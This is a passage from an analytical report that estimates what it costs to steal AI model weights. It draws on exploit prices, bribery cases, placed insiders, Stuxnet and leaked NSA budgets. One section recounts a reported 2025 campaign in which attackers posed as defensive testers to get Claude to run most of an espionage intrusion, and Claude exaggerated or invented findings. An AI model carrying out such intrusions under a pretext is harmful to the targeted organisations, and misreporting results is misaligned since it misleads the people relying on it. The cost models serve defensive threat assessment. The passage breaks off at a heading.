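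More than 40 states have publicly set up some kind of military cyber command, and Smeets argues that most observers underestimate how much time and money an effective one takes. He divides the task into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation, and considers people the most important. In his earlier article on cyber weapons, he recalls a military commander saying that the main obstacle to effective operations was "people, people, people." Governments have trouble keeping staff who can write code, because private companies pay them much more.

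He thinks zero-days get too much attention. He cites Rob Joyce, who said while leading the US National Security Agency's hacking unit that persistence and focus will get an attacker into any large network without zero-days.

If Smeets is right, an estimator who prices the exploits carefully and adds a token sum for everything else will misjudge what limits the attacker. If the invented operation spends $3.7 million on labour, $1 million on exploits and $100,000 on infrastructure, it costs $4.8 million. Halving exploit prices would lower that total by about 10 percent, while halving labour costs would lower it by 39 percent. Without labour, the estimate would be only $1.1 million, and halving exploit prices would appear to cut the cost of the attack by almost half.

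Organisation is harder to include in the estimate. The formula gives the same cost for 12 people working a year and 144 people working a month, but a hundred strangers can't learn a developer's network and each other's habits in a month. A newcomer with $10 million may be able to hire enough people and still not have a team that can carry out the operation. This is especially true of an attack on one AI developer's weights, because it has to be built around a specific target. Such operations require custom tools and considerable knowledge of the target's systems, according to a review of Smeets's book *No Shortcuts* from American University.

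The argument carries over only partly. Smeets is writing about armed forces, which often want to disrupt something and, unlike a thief, need legal approval and a military strategy. His evidence is mostly practitioners' accounts and case histories, so it can't show how much of the budget should go to people. DeSombre Bernsen gives exploits more weight for difficult targets, because she expects intelligence agencies to need zero-days or other custom-made tools to enter high-value, hard-to-reach systems. Joyce was talking about large networks in general, and a developer at SL3 or above should be harder to enter than most of them. For such a target, the estimator should include both the exploits and a team skilled in using them.

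### How much of the labour AI can replace

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude model to try to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

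People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from studying a network to attacking it. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. In another, it spent two to six hours extracting and sorting data, and a person spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to keep. At $25,000 a month, or about $156 an hour, the human time in the two examples would cost a total of $18 to $78.

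The campaign didn't need expensive software either. The group relied overwhelmingly on freely available security tools, and its own development work went mainly into connecting them to the AI. Anthropic doesn't say how much the group spent on the model, but the $20,000 AI search for software flaws mentioned earlier suggests that this cost can be small compared with a year of skilled labour.

However, tactical work is only part of the operation, so 80 to 90 percent of it is a smaller share of the whole. The table applies 85 percent to the invented operation above and leaves out the cost of the AI.

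| What AI does | Person-months left | Labour cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 148 | $3.7 million |
| 85% of studying the target, running the intrusion and analysis | 97 | $2.4 million |
| The same, plus 85% of building and testing malware | 63 | $1.6 million |
| 85% of every job | 22 | $0.6 million |

The kind of help Anthropic describes cuts the labour cost by about a third. If AI also builds and tests most of the malware, the operation needs 63 person-months, close to the 60 that an OC3 group has. Without AI, the group would have less than half the people it needed. AI could therefore make an operation feasible for a lower tier by reducing the number of people required, even if exploit prices stayed the same.

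How much money a model saves depends on local wages. Replacing 51 person-months, as in the second row, saves $1.3 million at the assumed US rate but only $320,000 to $590,000 at i-Soon's revenue per head. For a company like i-Soon, the greater benefit may be skill. If only four or five people in a department can carry out an intrusion, a model that can do so adds skill the company couldn't easily hire.

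Anthropic's estimate may understate the labour involved. The company could see only what the group did with Claude, and it found signs that the group later handed its access to other teams. The estimate leaves out those teams' work and any planning done elsewhere. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results. Later models are much more capable, as their success in finding software flaws shows, and may need less checking. An estimator today should therefore treat 80 to 90 percent as a 2025 figure and also run the calculation with a higher one.

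Relying on a commercial model adds a risk of exposure. The group got Claude to cooperate by pretending to do defensive security testing, but its sustained activity eventually led to its detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them and warned affected organisations. An attacker can avoid depending on a supplier by running a freely downloadable model on its own hardware, but it then has to pay for the hardware and will usually have a weaker model.

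The campaign also provides little evidence about attacks on a well-defended developer. If "a handful" means five, the group got into about one target in six. That is a good success rate for an attacker who will take whatever is available, but a thief who wants a particular model has to break into the company that holds it. Anthropic doesn't describe how well the victims had defended themselves, or whether the group reached their most closely guarded systems.

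The AI's speed could be a disadvantage. At its peak it made several requests a second, far faster than a person could work, and a developer that watches its network closely would have a good chance of noticing such a burst. An attacker can slow the AI down to avoid attention, but then people have to supervise the operation for longer. An estimator should therefore not apply the labour saving from a campaign against 30 organisations unchanged to an attack on a single hardened one.

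## Pricing human sources

Someone who works at the developer can give an attacker access that would otherwise require an exploit. Known bribes are often far smaller than exploit prices, but court papers and news stories usually give only the payment. The attacker also has to pay staff to find a suitable person and manage the relationship, which can take months. Each failed approach takes more staff time, and anyone who refuses may report the attacker and end the operation.

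### Known payments and offers

| Case | Person's role | Payment or offer | Loss caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase, 2024–25 | Support agents at an outsourcing firm in India | Allegedly $200 per photo of customer data | $311.2 million paid out in 2025 |
| C&M Software, Brazil, 2025 | IT worker | 15,000 reais (about $2,700) | About 800 million reais ($145 million), a preliminary estimate |
| BBC, 2025 | Reporter | 15%, then 25%, of a ransom (not accepted) | None |
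| Tesla, 2020 | Employee at the Nevada factory | $1 million (not accepted) | None |
| US Navy, arrested 2023 | Petty officer at a Californian base | $14,866 | Military information, no published dollar value |
| US Navy, arrested 2023 | Sailor on an assault ship | More than $12,000 | Military information, no published dollar value |
| Trenchant, 2022–25 | Senior executive | At least $1.3 million | $35 million, according to the Justice Department |

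The Navy figures come from the US Justice Department, and the Tesla offer comes from the criminal complaint. Joe Tidy, the BBC's cyber correspondent, gave his own account of the offer he received.

The Coinbase price is less certain because it comes from a class-action complaint against TaskUs, the outsourcing firm. The complaint alleges that one agent sometimes took 200 photos a day, which at $200 each would have earned her $40,000 (Weiss, 2025, *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers*). A summary on the website of the crypto exchange MEXC puts the bribes at at least $500,000 in total, enough for 2,500 photos. But Coinbase counted more than 69,000 affected customers, and one photo per customer would have cost $13.8 million. TaskUs denies the allegations and says it found only two employees who stole data. The $200 may be a fair guide to the price of one photo,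 but the $500,000 total could be wrong by a factor of almost 30.

Even a correct total would cover only one step of the crime. The agents did not provide passwords, so the criminals still had to impersonate Coinbase staff and persuade customers to hand over their money. An alleged hacker quoted in Weiss and Roberts' *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (2025) said his team bribed the agents and gave the data to other groups, which ran the scams and shared the proceeds. The hackers also targeted other outsourcing firms but succeeded in only some cases, and nobody has published what the failures cost them. The $311.2 million, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *Coinbase Global, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026), is Coinbase's own figure for customer reimbursements and legal costs.

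The Brazilian IT worker was employed by C&M Software, which connects banks to the country's instant payment system. He told police he had sold his login to hackers, according to the Associated Press (2025). The Record's *Brazilian police arrest IT worker over $100 million cyber theft* gives the price as about $2,700. Security Affairs' *IT Worker arrested for selling access in $100M PIX cyber heist* divides that into 5,000 reais for access and 10,000 for helping build a tool to divert the money, so the access alone cost about $900. LACNIC (2025), the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, cites a preliminary central bank estimate that the thieves took 800 million reais from eight institutions. Other reported figures range from 400 million to 3 billion reais.

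In the Brazilian case, the loss of 800 million reais was about 53,000 times the bribe. At Coinbase, the loss was about 600 times the bribes if they totaled $500,000, and a smaller multiple if they totaled more. An estimator therefore can't infer the price of a source from the value of the target. The source may have little idea what the access is worth to the buyer.

The BBC and Tesla figures are offers, and like the brokers' advertised prices for exploits, they show only what a buyer said it would pay. Tidy's contact, who claimed to belong to the Medusa ransomware group, said the ransom could reach tens of millions of dollars. A quarter of a $20 million ransom would be $5 million, but the group would owe Tidy nothing unless the BBC paid. A thief who wants to use stolen model weights has no ransom to share and must pay the insider from the operation's budget. The man who approached the Tesla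 employee had travelled from Russia to Nevada to do it. The employee told Tesla, which told the FBI, and the man was arrested during the trip.

### How far these prices carry over

Most of these people had low pay and modest access, while AI researchers are highly paid and some can reach the weights. One way to adjust for pay is to ask what a source stands to lose. Someone who cares only about money would want at least this much:

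**minimum payment = chance of getting caught × income lost if caught**

The TaskUs agents earned $500 to $700 a month, according to Weiss and Roberts. Ten years' pay at $600 a month is $72,000, so with a 10 percent chance of getting caught, the minimum bribe is $7,200. For a researcher on an assumed $1 million a year, ten years' pay is $10 million and the minimum is $1 million, which equals RAND's budget ceiling for OC3. If the developer watches its staff closely enough to raise the chance of getting caught to 50 percent, the researcher's minimum rises to $5 million, half the ceiling for OC4. The threat of prison would raise it further.

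But real sources don't follow this formula closely. The petty officer took $14,866 over nearly two years, less than one year's pay, and received a 27-month prison sentence. At Coinbase, if two agents shared $500,000, each received between 30 and 42 years' wages. For a researcher paid $1 million a year, those multiples give a price anywhere from under $1 million to about $42 million, too wide a range to be useful.

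A researcher might help a foreign government out of conviction rather than for money, or because someone has threatened a relative. Others may not realise they are helping an attacker. Prosecutors said the petty officer's contact claimed to be a researcher gathering information for investors, so that small payment may not be the price of knowingly spying. The attacker may pay nothing to someone who acts from fear or by mistake, in which case the main cost is staff time. Other researchers would refuse any sum, so an average price across all these people would be meaningless.

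The Trenchant case shows that high pay and seniority don't guarantee loyalty, since the thief, Peter Williams, was one of the company's executives. His $1.3 million is the closest figure in the table to a price for a senior insider at a well-defended company. But it is a single case, and he was selling finished tools that he could take himself. At a hardened developer with copy-resistant interfaces, a bribed researcher may be able to give an attacker a way in but not the files.

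The table also includes only cases that came to light. Its prices may be too low if careless sources are cheaper than careful ones, or too high if large payments are easier to trace. The success rate is even harder to judge, because five of the seven rows describe people who took the money, but the table leaves out everyone who quietly refused and every source who was never caught.

### Placed employees

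Instead of recruiting someone who already works at the developer, an attacker can train its own person to get a job there. The training is expensive, but the attacker can use the same person against several targets, and the victim pays the salary:

**cost per target = training ÷ number of targets + supervision − wages passed back**

Suppose training costs $600,000 and covers three targets, supervision costs $100,000 a year, and the employee passes back $150,000 a year in wages. Over two years at one target, the attacker spends $200,000 on training and $200,000 on supervision and receives $300,000 in wages, for a net cost of $100,000.

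North Korea's remote IT workers show that placing employees can even be profitable. The US government said in 2022 that some earned more than $300,000 a year. In July 2025, a court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers, partly by keeping their company laptops at her home. The workers she helped had obtained jobs at 309 US companies, and the scheme brought in more than $17 million, about $55,000 per company. Most North Korean IT workers appear to want the wages, but the FBI has warned that some also steal source code and demand money for it.

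Those 309 jobs are weak evidence about any one developer, because the workers could go to whichever employer accepted them. A thief who wants a particular model has to pass the background checks at the company that holds it, and then get a role with useful access. RAND gave an OC4 placement a score equivalent to a 40 to 60 percent chance of success, but it assumed an average technology company.

Time may be a greater obstacle than money. RAND allows an OC4 operation one year, and someone sent to take a job at the developer might spend most of it getting hired and gaining colleagues' trust. An OC5 operation has years and may already have someone inside. Using that person adds little to the attacker's spending, but losing them to exposure can be a serious setback because a replacement would take years to put in place.

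### Linwei Ding

The evidence suggests that Linwei Ding, a Google engineer with a second career in China, stole from the company on his own initiative rather than as a planted agent. He joined Google in May 2019 and began copying confidential files to a personal account three years later. *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), the US Department of Justice's original indictment, describes an offer from a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, to become its chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and stock.

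That comes to about $178,000 a year, but it would be wrong to treat it as the price of Google's secrets. The Wire China, which reconstructed the case from trial evidence, dates the formal offer to June 2022, the month after the first upload. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the secrets to anyone. He soon left Rongshu and founded his own company, while Google still paid his salary.

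In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The judge found no indication at trial that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, according to the ruling quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

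The trade-secret convictions stand. In September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing and that the State Department has sanctioned his business network.

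The judge called Ding's theft from Google "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Yet Google didn't notice it for about 18 months, even though it logged file transfers and limited access to sensitive documents. Ding uploaded more than 14,000 pages, according to The Wire China. When Google noticed 66 of his files in December 2023, an investigator accepted his written assurance that he had deleted them and closed the case. Google discovered the rest only after a tip three weeks later.

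This is better evidence about stealing know-how than about stealing weights. Fourteen thousand pages take up far less space than a terabyte of model weights, so a limit on outgoing data would hinder a thief copying weights far more than one copying documents.

Ding also shows why an estimator should consider insiders whom no attacker has recruited. The estimator can calculate this risk without including a payment. Suppose 200 employees have useful access, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding to steal in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 18 percent. If the developer limits access to 50 employees, it falls to about 5 percent.

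### What to price and what to treat as a chance

An estimator can price staff time and the training and supervision of a placed employee. The known bribes are a rough guide to what low-paid staff with modest access might accept. For someone who can reach the weights, the estimator has to assume a payment and separately estimate the chance that anyone will help.

Suppose the attacker offers $1 million, and each approach takes two person-months of work, or $50,000 at the rate used earlier. Of the people approached, 5 percent accept, 20 percent report it, and the rest refuse and stay quiet. If the first report ends the operation, the attacker succeeds only if someone accepts before anyone reports. With unlimited money, the chance is:

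**chance of recruiting a source = chance of acceptance ÷ (chance of acceptance + chance of a report)**

That is 5 ÷ 25, or 20 percent. A limited budget makes it lower.

| Most approaches the attacker can afford | Maximum cost of approaches | Chance of recruiting a source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | 5% |
| 5 | $250,000 | 15% |
| 10 | $500,000 | 19% |
| No limit | No limit | 20% |

After ten approaches, paying for more hardly improves the attacker's chance of success. The developer can change that chance much more by encouraging staff to report approaches. If 45 percent of those approached did so, the attacker's chance would fall from 20 percent to 10 percent, even with unlimited money. At the original reporting rate, the chance falls to 4 percent if the path needs two sources, because both must accept before anyone reports.

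These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones at an AI developer. If the chance of acceptance could be anywhere from 1 to 10 percent, the attacker's best possible chance ranges from about 5 to 33 percent. An estimator could also start from RAND's bribery score for OC3 and OC4, which is equivalent to a 60 to 80 percent chance. But that score also assumes an average company, and RAND reports that experts' views on human intelligence varied widely. The scores already account for whether an attacker would go ahead given the costs and risks, so the estimator shouldn't reduce them again for that reason.

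In the example, an attacker with no limit on approaches makes four on average, for $200,000, and pays the $1 million one time in five, so the average spending is $400,000. The estimator should include this amount in the path's expected spending and multiply the path's chance of success by 20 percent. Dividing the $400,000 by 20 percent would instead give a price of $2 million per recruited source. That price would suggest that an attacker with $2 million can expect to get a source, although four out of five attackers would fail however much money they had.

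## Checking the method against operations whose cost is known

If component prices are a good guide, adding them up for a past operation should give roughly what the attacker spent. Very few operations have a publicly known cost, and none of those was a theft of model weights. Three of them are described in enough detail for a comparison.

| Case | Reported figure | What it paid for | Sum of component prices | Reported figure divided by the sum |
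|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Hundreds of millions of dollars | A complete sabotage operation | $4.7 million | About 40, if the operation cost $200 million |
| San Bernardino iPhone | $900,000 | A tool for unlocking one type of phone | $500,000 to $1 million | 0.9 to 1.8 |
| i-Soon | $10,000 to $75,000 | One hacked email inbox | $13,500 to $51,000 | 0.2 to 5.6 |

The sums for the iPhone and the inboxes are fairly close, but each of those figures covers a single product. Stuxnet is the only complete operation in the table, and its sum is far too low.

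### Stuxnet

The United States and Israel designed Stuxnet to sabotage the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Slayton (2017) compared the attackers' costs with Iran's in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*. According to her *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars, while Iran spent only tens of millions on defence. Both sides seemed to value Iran's nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year, so she doubts that either worried much about the cost. At that valuation, even a three-month delay would be worth $2.5 billion, though she thinks Stuxnet achieved less than that.

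Slayton calls her figures order-of-magnitude estimates and says she did the analysis largely to show how uncertain such estimates are. The Stuxnet comparison is therefore between two estimates, one of which counts much more of the operation.

The other estimate is a component sum by Malone (2012), in *Offense-defense balance in cyberspace*, a master's thesis by a US Army major.

| Component | Malone's assumption | Cost |
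|---|---|---|
| Staff | Ten people for four years, at $87,644 a year each | $3.51 million |
| Computing | Twice the average IT spending per head at the US nuclear security agency | $0.24 million |
| Test equipment | One centrifuge | $0.02 million |
| Secrecy | 25 percent on top of everything else | $0.94 million |
| **Total** | | **$4.71 million** |

Malone puts Iran's defence spending at about $34 million, which agrees with Slayton's "tens of millions". They disagree only about what the attack cost, but the gap is so large that Malone concludes the defender spent $7 for every $1 the attacker spent, while Slayton concludes the attacker spent more.

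Better prices close only part of the gap. Malone included no exploits, although Stuxnet used four zero-days. The top price for a Windows exploit in a 2012 chart reproduced in *Confirmed Historical Prices* is $120,000, so four would add $480,000. Paying each staff member $300,000 a year, including overheads, raises the cost of labour to $12 million and makes the separate computing line unnecessary. Malone also cites reporting that the attackers tested the code on real centrifuges. Each cascade, or group of centrifuges, at Natanz had 164 machines, so a full test cascade would cost $3.3 million at Malone's price. Adding 25 percent for secrecy brings the new total to about $20 million, a tenth of $200 million.

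Most of the remaining gap probably comes from people Malone didn't count. He based his team of ten on an estimate by the security company Symantec that five to ten people had written the code in six months. Symantec explicitly left out managers, quality testers and the staff needed to build test systems. Malone extended the work to four years but kept the team at ten. At $300,000 a year each, $200 million would pay for about 167 people over four years.

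Slayton thinks intelligence was the greatest expense. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), she explains that the attackers needed to know exactly how Iran controlled the pressure in its centrifuges. Engineers pass much of that knowledge to one another without writing it down, so getting it took human spies as well as hackers. Bellovin argues in *The Economics of Cyberwar* that an attack on any well-defended target needs excellent intelligence. An estimate for a hardened AI developer should therefore include the cost of learning how it stores and guards the weights, which may take far more people than the intrusion.

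Concealment was expensive too. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes an estimate by Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack. The attackers wanted the damage to look like ordinary unreliability. Malone's 25 percent covers a different cost, that of keeping a project secret while people work on it.

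A still higher figure comes from a Dutch newspaper investigation, described by SecurityWeek, in which a source said Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, had put Stuxnet's development cost at $1 billion to $2 billion. Two well-known security researchers, Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen, doubted the figure. Cluley, in *Stuxnet*, also found a billion dollars hard to take seriously without an explanation of the calculation. According to a reader's comment under Cluley's article, Raiu suggested $20 million for creating Stuxnet and $1 billion for the whole operation. The comment is poor evidence for either number, but it shows how a disagreement about cost can be about what to include. The Times of Israel's *Mutually assured cyber destruction?* reports a cost of "hundreds of millions, maybe billions" for Nitro Zeus, a much larger American plan against Iran of which Stuxnet was a small part.

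Stuxnet is not a reason to multiply the estimated price of a theft by 40. Slayton argues that causing physical damage is much harder and more expensive than breaching an information system. Someone copying weights doesn't have to break machinery and needs no test centrifuges. Sabotage may also be possible for less than Stuxnet cost. Langner (2013) argues in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that attackers could carry out similar attacks without a state's resources.

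### The San Bernardino iPhone

In 2016, the FBI paid for a tool to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. James Comey, then the FBI's director, said the tool cost more than he would earn in the seven years and four months left in his job. IAPP's *FBI director hints agency paid over $1M to crack San Bernardino iPhone* repeats NBC's calculation that this meant about $1.3 million. Days later, a Reuters story published by Fortune, *The FBI Paid Less Than People Thought to Hack the San Bernardino iPhone* (2016), put the price below $1 million.

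*Sen. Feinstein cites fee she says FBI paid for hacking tool* (Tucker, 2017) reports that the $900,000 figure became public in 2017 when Senator Dianne Feinstein mentioned it, although the FBI considered it classified. Digital Trends reports that a judge later allowed the FBI to keep the price and the supplier's name secret. Compared with the $900,000 figure, the first public estimate, which was based on a hint from the head of the FBI, was 44 percent too high.

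The closest component price is Zerodium's offer for an iPhone exploit in November 2015, which was $500,000 and briefly $1 million. The FBI paid 1.8 times the lower figure and 0.9 times the higher one. But Zerodium wanted an exploit that worked remotely, whereas the FBI already had the phone. A remote exploit is usually worth more, so some of the agreement may be luck. An estimate based on an iPhone exploit that sold for $250,000 in 2012 would have been too low by a factor of 3.6.

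The payment can be used to check the price of one component, but not whether an estimator has included all the others. The FBI didn't have to find the phone on a network, avoid an alert security team or keep control of it for months. Comey also said the tool would work on similar iPhones with the same software, so the $900,000 bought a way to unlock more than one phone. If the FBI used it on 100 phones, the average cost would be $9,000 per phone.

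Prices for phone unlocking soon fell further. By 2018, police could pay the Israeli company Cellebrite $1,500 to unlock a phone, or buy a $15,000 device from its competitor Grayshift that unlocked 300 phones, at $50 each. These products may not have matched the FBI's tool, but an estimate that still used $900,000 as the price of unlocking one phone could have been 600 times too high. The price of an urgent first purchase can go out of date quickly once companies sell the same service to many customers.

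### What i-Soon charged

i-Soon's customers were Chinese government agencies. The Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment*, made public in March 2025, says the company charged them about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it successfully hacked. Analysis of the contents cost extra. Its leaked files include a price of $55,000 for breaking into Vietnam's economy ministry.

Suppose one operator takes two months to get into an inbox and uses $1,000 worth of servers and domain names. At i-Soon's revenue per employee, calculated earlier, the total is $13,500 to about $24,000. At the American rate of $25,000 a month, it is $51,000. These totals all fall within i-Soon's price range, but that range is so wide that many other guesses would fit too. The check is also partly circular, because the revenue per employee includes what customers paid for inboxes.

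The indictment also puts i-Soon's 2021 revenue at tens of millions of dollars, at least twice the $9.7 million (70 million yuan) its chief executive claimed. If the indictment is right, the estimate of revenue per employee should at least double. Mistaking yuan for dollars could explain the difference.

Even an accurate price list wouldn't give the cost of an intrusion, for several reasons:

- Customers paid only for successes, so i-Soon had to cover its failures from what it charged for the rest.
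- i-Soon sometimes stole data on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer. It worked with at least 43 bureaus of two ministries, so it could sell to several customers or to none.
- Customers sometimes helped. In 2017, a police officer gave i-Soon the administrator's username and password for a New York newspaper's website, an input that would not appear in i-Soon's costs.
- One break-in could open many inboxes. i-Soon reached about 200 email addresses at an American religious organisation after compromising a mail server. At its usual prices, 200 inboxes would bring in $2 million to $15 million, but nobody has shown that it sold them all or that the break-in cost anything like that much.

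The failures are more relevant to a well-defended developer. In October 2017, i-Soon sent phishing emails to more than 100 accounts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency and got into none. In 2018, a former i-Soon employee tried to get into about 63 accounts at the Commerce Department and its trade agency and also failed, partly because the trade agency used multifactor authentication. The Department of Justice press release still lists these agencies among the victims. An analyst who counted every named victim as a success would wrongly conclude that $75,000 was enough to read a military intelligence agency's email.

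### Averages from the leaked US budget

The 2013 US intelligence budget, leaked by Edward Snowden, gives costs from the top down. The Japan Times' *Secret documents detail U.S. war in cyberspace* (2013) reports 231 offensive operations in 2011 and a $652 million project, GENIE, that placed hidden implants in foreign computers and network equipment. SecurityWeek adds that most of these operations targeted Iran, Russia, China and North Korea.

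The NSA's *Computer Network Operations* budget pages show that the $652 million was the request for 2013. GENIE spent $615.2 million in 2011, the right year to compare with the operations. Dividing that by the 231 operations gives about $2.7 million each. But the pages don't connect GENIE's spending to those operations, and much of the money paid for long-term spying and developing tools. Some of the operations may also have used money from other programmes.

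The average cost of GENIE's work depends even more on what the analyst counts. The next table divides the 2013 request by each of three targets the project had for that year.

| What is counted | Target | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Implants in place | 85,000–96,000 | $6,800–7,700 |
| Active accesses | 9,000–10,000 | $65,000–72,000 |
| Accesses cited in intelligence reports | 750–800 | $815,000–869,000 |

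The same budget therefore gives an average of either $7,000 or more than $800,000, depending on what is counted. The last row comes closest to the cost of a useful result, but access can be useful without appearing in a report. Many of the implants may also have been installed in earlier years and paid for from those years' budgets.

All of these averages could be low even if a few targets were very expensive. If 84,900 of 85,000 implants cost $1,000 each, the other 100 could cost almost $5.7 million each and the average would still be $7,700. A hardened developer would probably resemble the expensive 100. The NSA says that when it can't reach a target remotely, it sends people to place hardware or modified software in or near it.

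The budget gives a separate figure for one effort, a saving of $3.4 million from the end of a one-year project to deliver equipment containing implants to al-Qaeda. This figure is a much better guide to the cost of one demanding operation than any of the averages, though it may leave out staff and tools the NSA already had. It is in the same range as the $4.8 million total for the invented operation earlier, but one budget line isn't enough to confirm an invented example.

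GENIE's 2013 budget request covered 1,231 civilian and 639 military positions, at about $348,000 per position. That is close to the $300,000 labour cost assumed for a US contractor, although the budget also pays for outside contractors and expensive equipment.

The pages also show that the earlier figure of $25.1 million for buying software flaws was an increase over 2012, for "additional covert purchases", so the NSA's total spending on flaws was probably higher. Some of the $25.1 million may also have gone towards keeping tools working on systems the agency had already entered. The estimate of 100 to 600 exploits therefore doesn't cover everything the agency bought that year. Even so, the increase was less than 4 percent of GENIE's budget, which fits Smeets's view that exploits are a small part of what a cyber force needs.

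### Which way the sums are wrong

For an attacker starting from nothing, a sum of component prices is more likely to be too low than too high. Prices for exploits and servers are easier to find than the cost of studying a target, so estimators tend to leave that cost out. The Stuxnet case suggests that this can make an estimate too low by a factor of ten or more, even after correcting wages and equipment prices. But Stuxnet is a single case, and it was sabotage rather than theft, so we can't use it to calculate a correction for theft estimates.

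For an established agency, counting the full price of every tool can instead overstate its marginal cost, as RAND warned. According to its budget pages, the NSA usually enters a system with "existing tools, implants and infrastructure" to limit risk and cost.

The cases are therefore useful for catching errors of a factor of ten. If an estimator prices a year-long attack on a hardened developer at $50,000, less than i-Soon charged for some inboxes, the estimate probably leaves something out. The cases can't show whether the right figure is $5 million or $10 million, or how likely the attack is to succeed. Slayton doubts that anyone can predict the minimum cost or the odds precisely, because every target system is different.

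### Published claims about AI developers

Prices for attacks on AI companies are even harder to find. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the American firm Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers and former state hackers. They conclude that China's Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI developers. In earlier work, insiders had told them that states were regularly stealing model weights. Their summary gives no price for these thefts.

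OECD's *US AI Datacenters Face Chinese Espionage and Sabotage Risks* (2025), an AI incident database entry, describes a report on past thefts of AI companies' intellectual property and on attacks that could disable data centres for months. The entry doesn't give a cost for either. An estimator should leave the cost of disabling a data centre out of a theft estimate, because doing so doesn't give the attacker a copy of the weights.

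The same applies to flyingpenguin's *Datacenters Are America's National Security Blunder Vulnerable to Small Drones*, which describes Iranian drones hitting two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaging a third in Bahrain in March 2026. The price of those drones would help someone estimate the cost of disrupting cloud services. A thief might also use force to enter a building, but would then have to find the right machines, defeat any encryption and leave with the data.

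### The operations nobody hears about

Like the known exploit sales and bribes, the known operations are only those that someone detected, leaked or prosecuted. A successful theft from a well-defended developer is among the operations least likely to become public, because the thief is skilled enough to avoid notice and the company may not want to disclose its loss.

Stuxnet shows how this can hide the more expensive work. Langner found that it contained two attacks. One changed the speed of the centrifuges, and the other, which was about ten times as complex, raised their pressure. Someone submitted code containing the pressure attack to a public virus-scanning service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood it at the time. Researchers discovered Stuxnet only in 2010, after the attackers had switched to the simpler attack and become less careful about secrecy. Most later studies concentrated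 on the simpler attack.

A made-up example shows how large the bias could be. Suppose attackers carry out 900 operations at $100,000 each and 100 at $10 million each. Half of the cheap ones become public, but only 5 percent of the expensive ones do. The true average cost is $1.09 million, while the public cases average about $209,000. A random sample of ten public cases would have about a 90 percent chance of including no expensive operations.

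Hidden operations aren't always expensive, though. An employee who quietly copies files may spend almost nothing and never get caught. Insiders told Harris and Harris that thefts were regular and that security at the companies was weak. If they're right, some of those thefts may have been cheap. Harris and Harris say security at most of the companies has improved somewhat since then, so low prices for past thefts would be a poor guide to the cost of stealing from a developer at SL3 or above.

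Brandon Valeriano, who reviewed Slayton's article, thought public breaches and military exercises could provide good data on the chance of success. Slayton disagreed, pointing out that successful intruders rarely reveal the dead ends they tried first, even when a breach is public, and that those dead ends are part of the cost. She had also asked an organiser of the NSA's annual defence exercise how many attempts a successful break-in took. The organisers didn't record that, partly because counting attempts would distract the attackers. The organiser also said the exercises weren't realistic enough to be a good source of data.

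## A worked estimate set against the tier budgets

The quickest way to compare exploit prices with RAND's budgets is to assume an attacker needs one exploit for each independent security layer. The table does this using the lowest and highest prices in RAND's range for a zero-day.

| Security level | Layers | Cost at $2.5 million each | Share of the matching tier's ceiling | Cost at $10,000 each | Share of the matching tier's ceiling |
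|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | 2 | $5 million | 500% of OC3's | $20,000 | 2% |
| SL4 | 4 | $10 million | 100% of OC4's | $40,000 | 0.4% |
| SL5 | 8 | $20 million | 2% of OC5's | $80,000 | 0.008% |

At the top price, a crime group with $1 million can't afford to attack a developer at SL3, while a state operation with $10 million can just afford to attack one at SL4. At the bottom price, the same crime group could buy exploits for all eight layers of SL5 with 8 percent of its budget, so money no longer separates OC3 from OC4 or OC5.

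The sum equals the tier's ceiling when each exploit costs $500,000 for SL3, $2.5 million for SL4 and $125 million for SL5. Six of the eight known sales listed earlier were at or below $500,000, so the SL3 sum could easily fall above or below its ceiling. The SL5 result is much less likely to change, because even the highest advertised offers were only $20 million. The SL4 sum matches its ceiling exactly by coincidence, since the $2.5 million price comes from a broker's 2019 offer for a phone exploit.

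Counting one exploit per layer also oversimplifies an attack. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that real campaigns typically combine several kinds of attack, in sequence or in parallel, so an intruder may get past one layer with a stolen password and another with an employee's help. RAND adds that defending against an attacker with two zero-days is very different from defending against one with 50. Fifty zero-days would cost $125 million at the top price, which only OC5 could pay, but $500,000 at the bottom price, which is half of OC3's maximum budget.

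### A fictional developer at SL4

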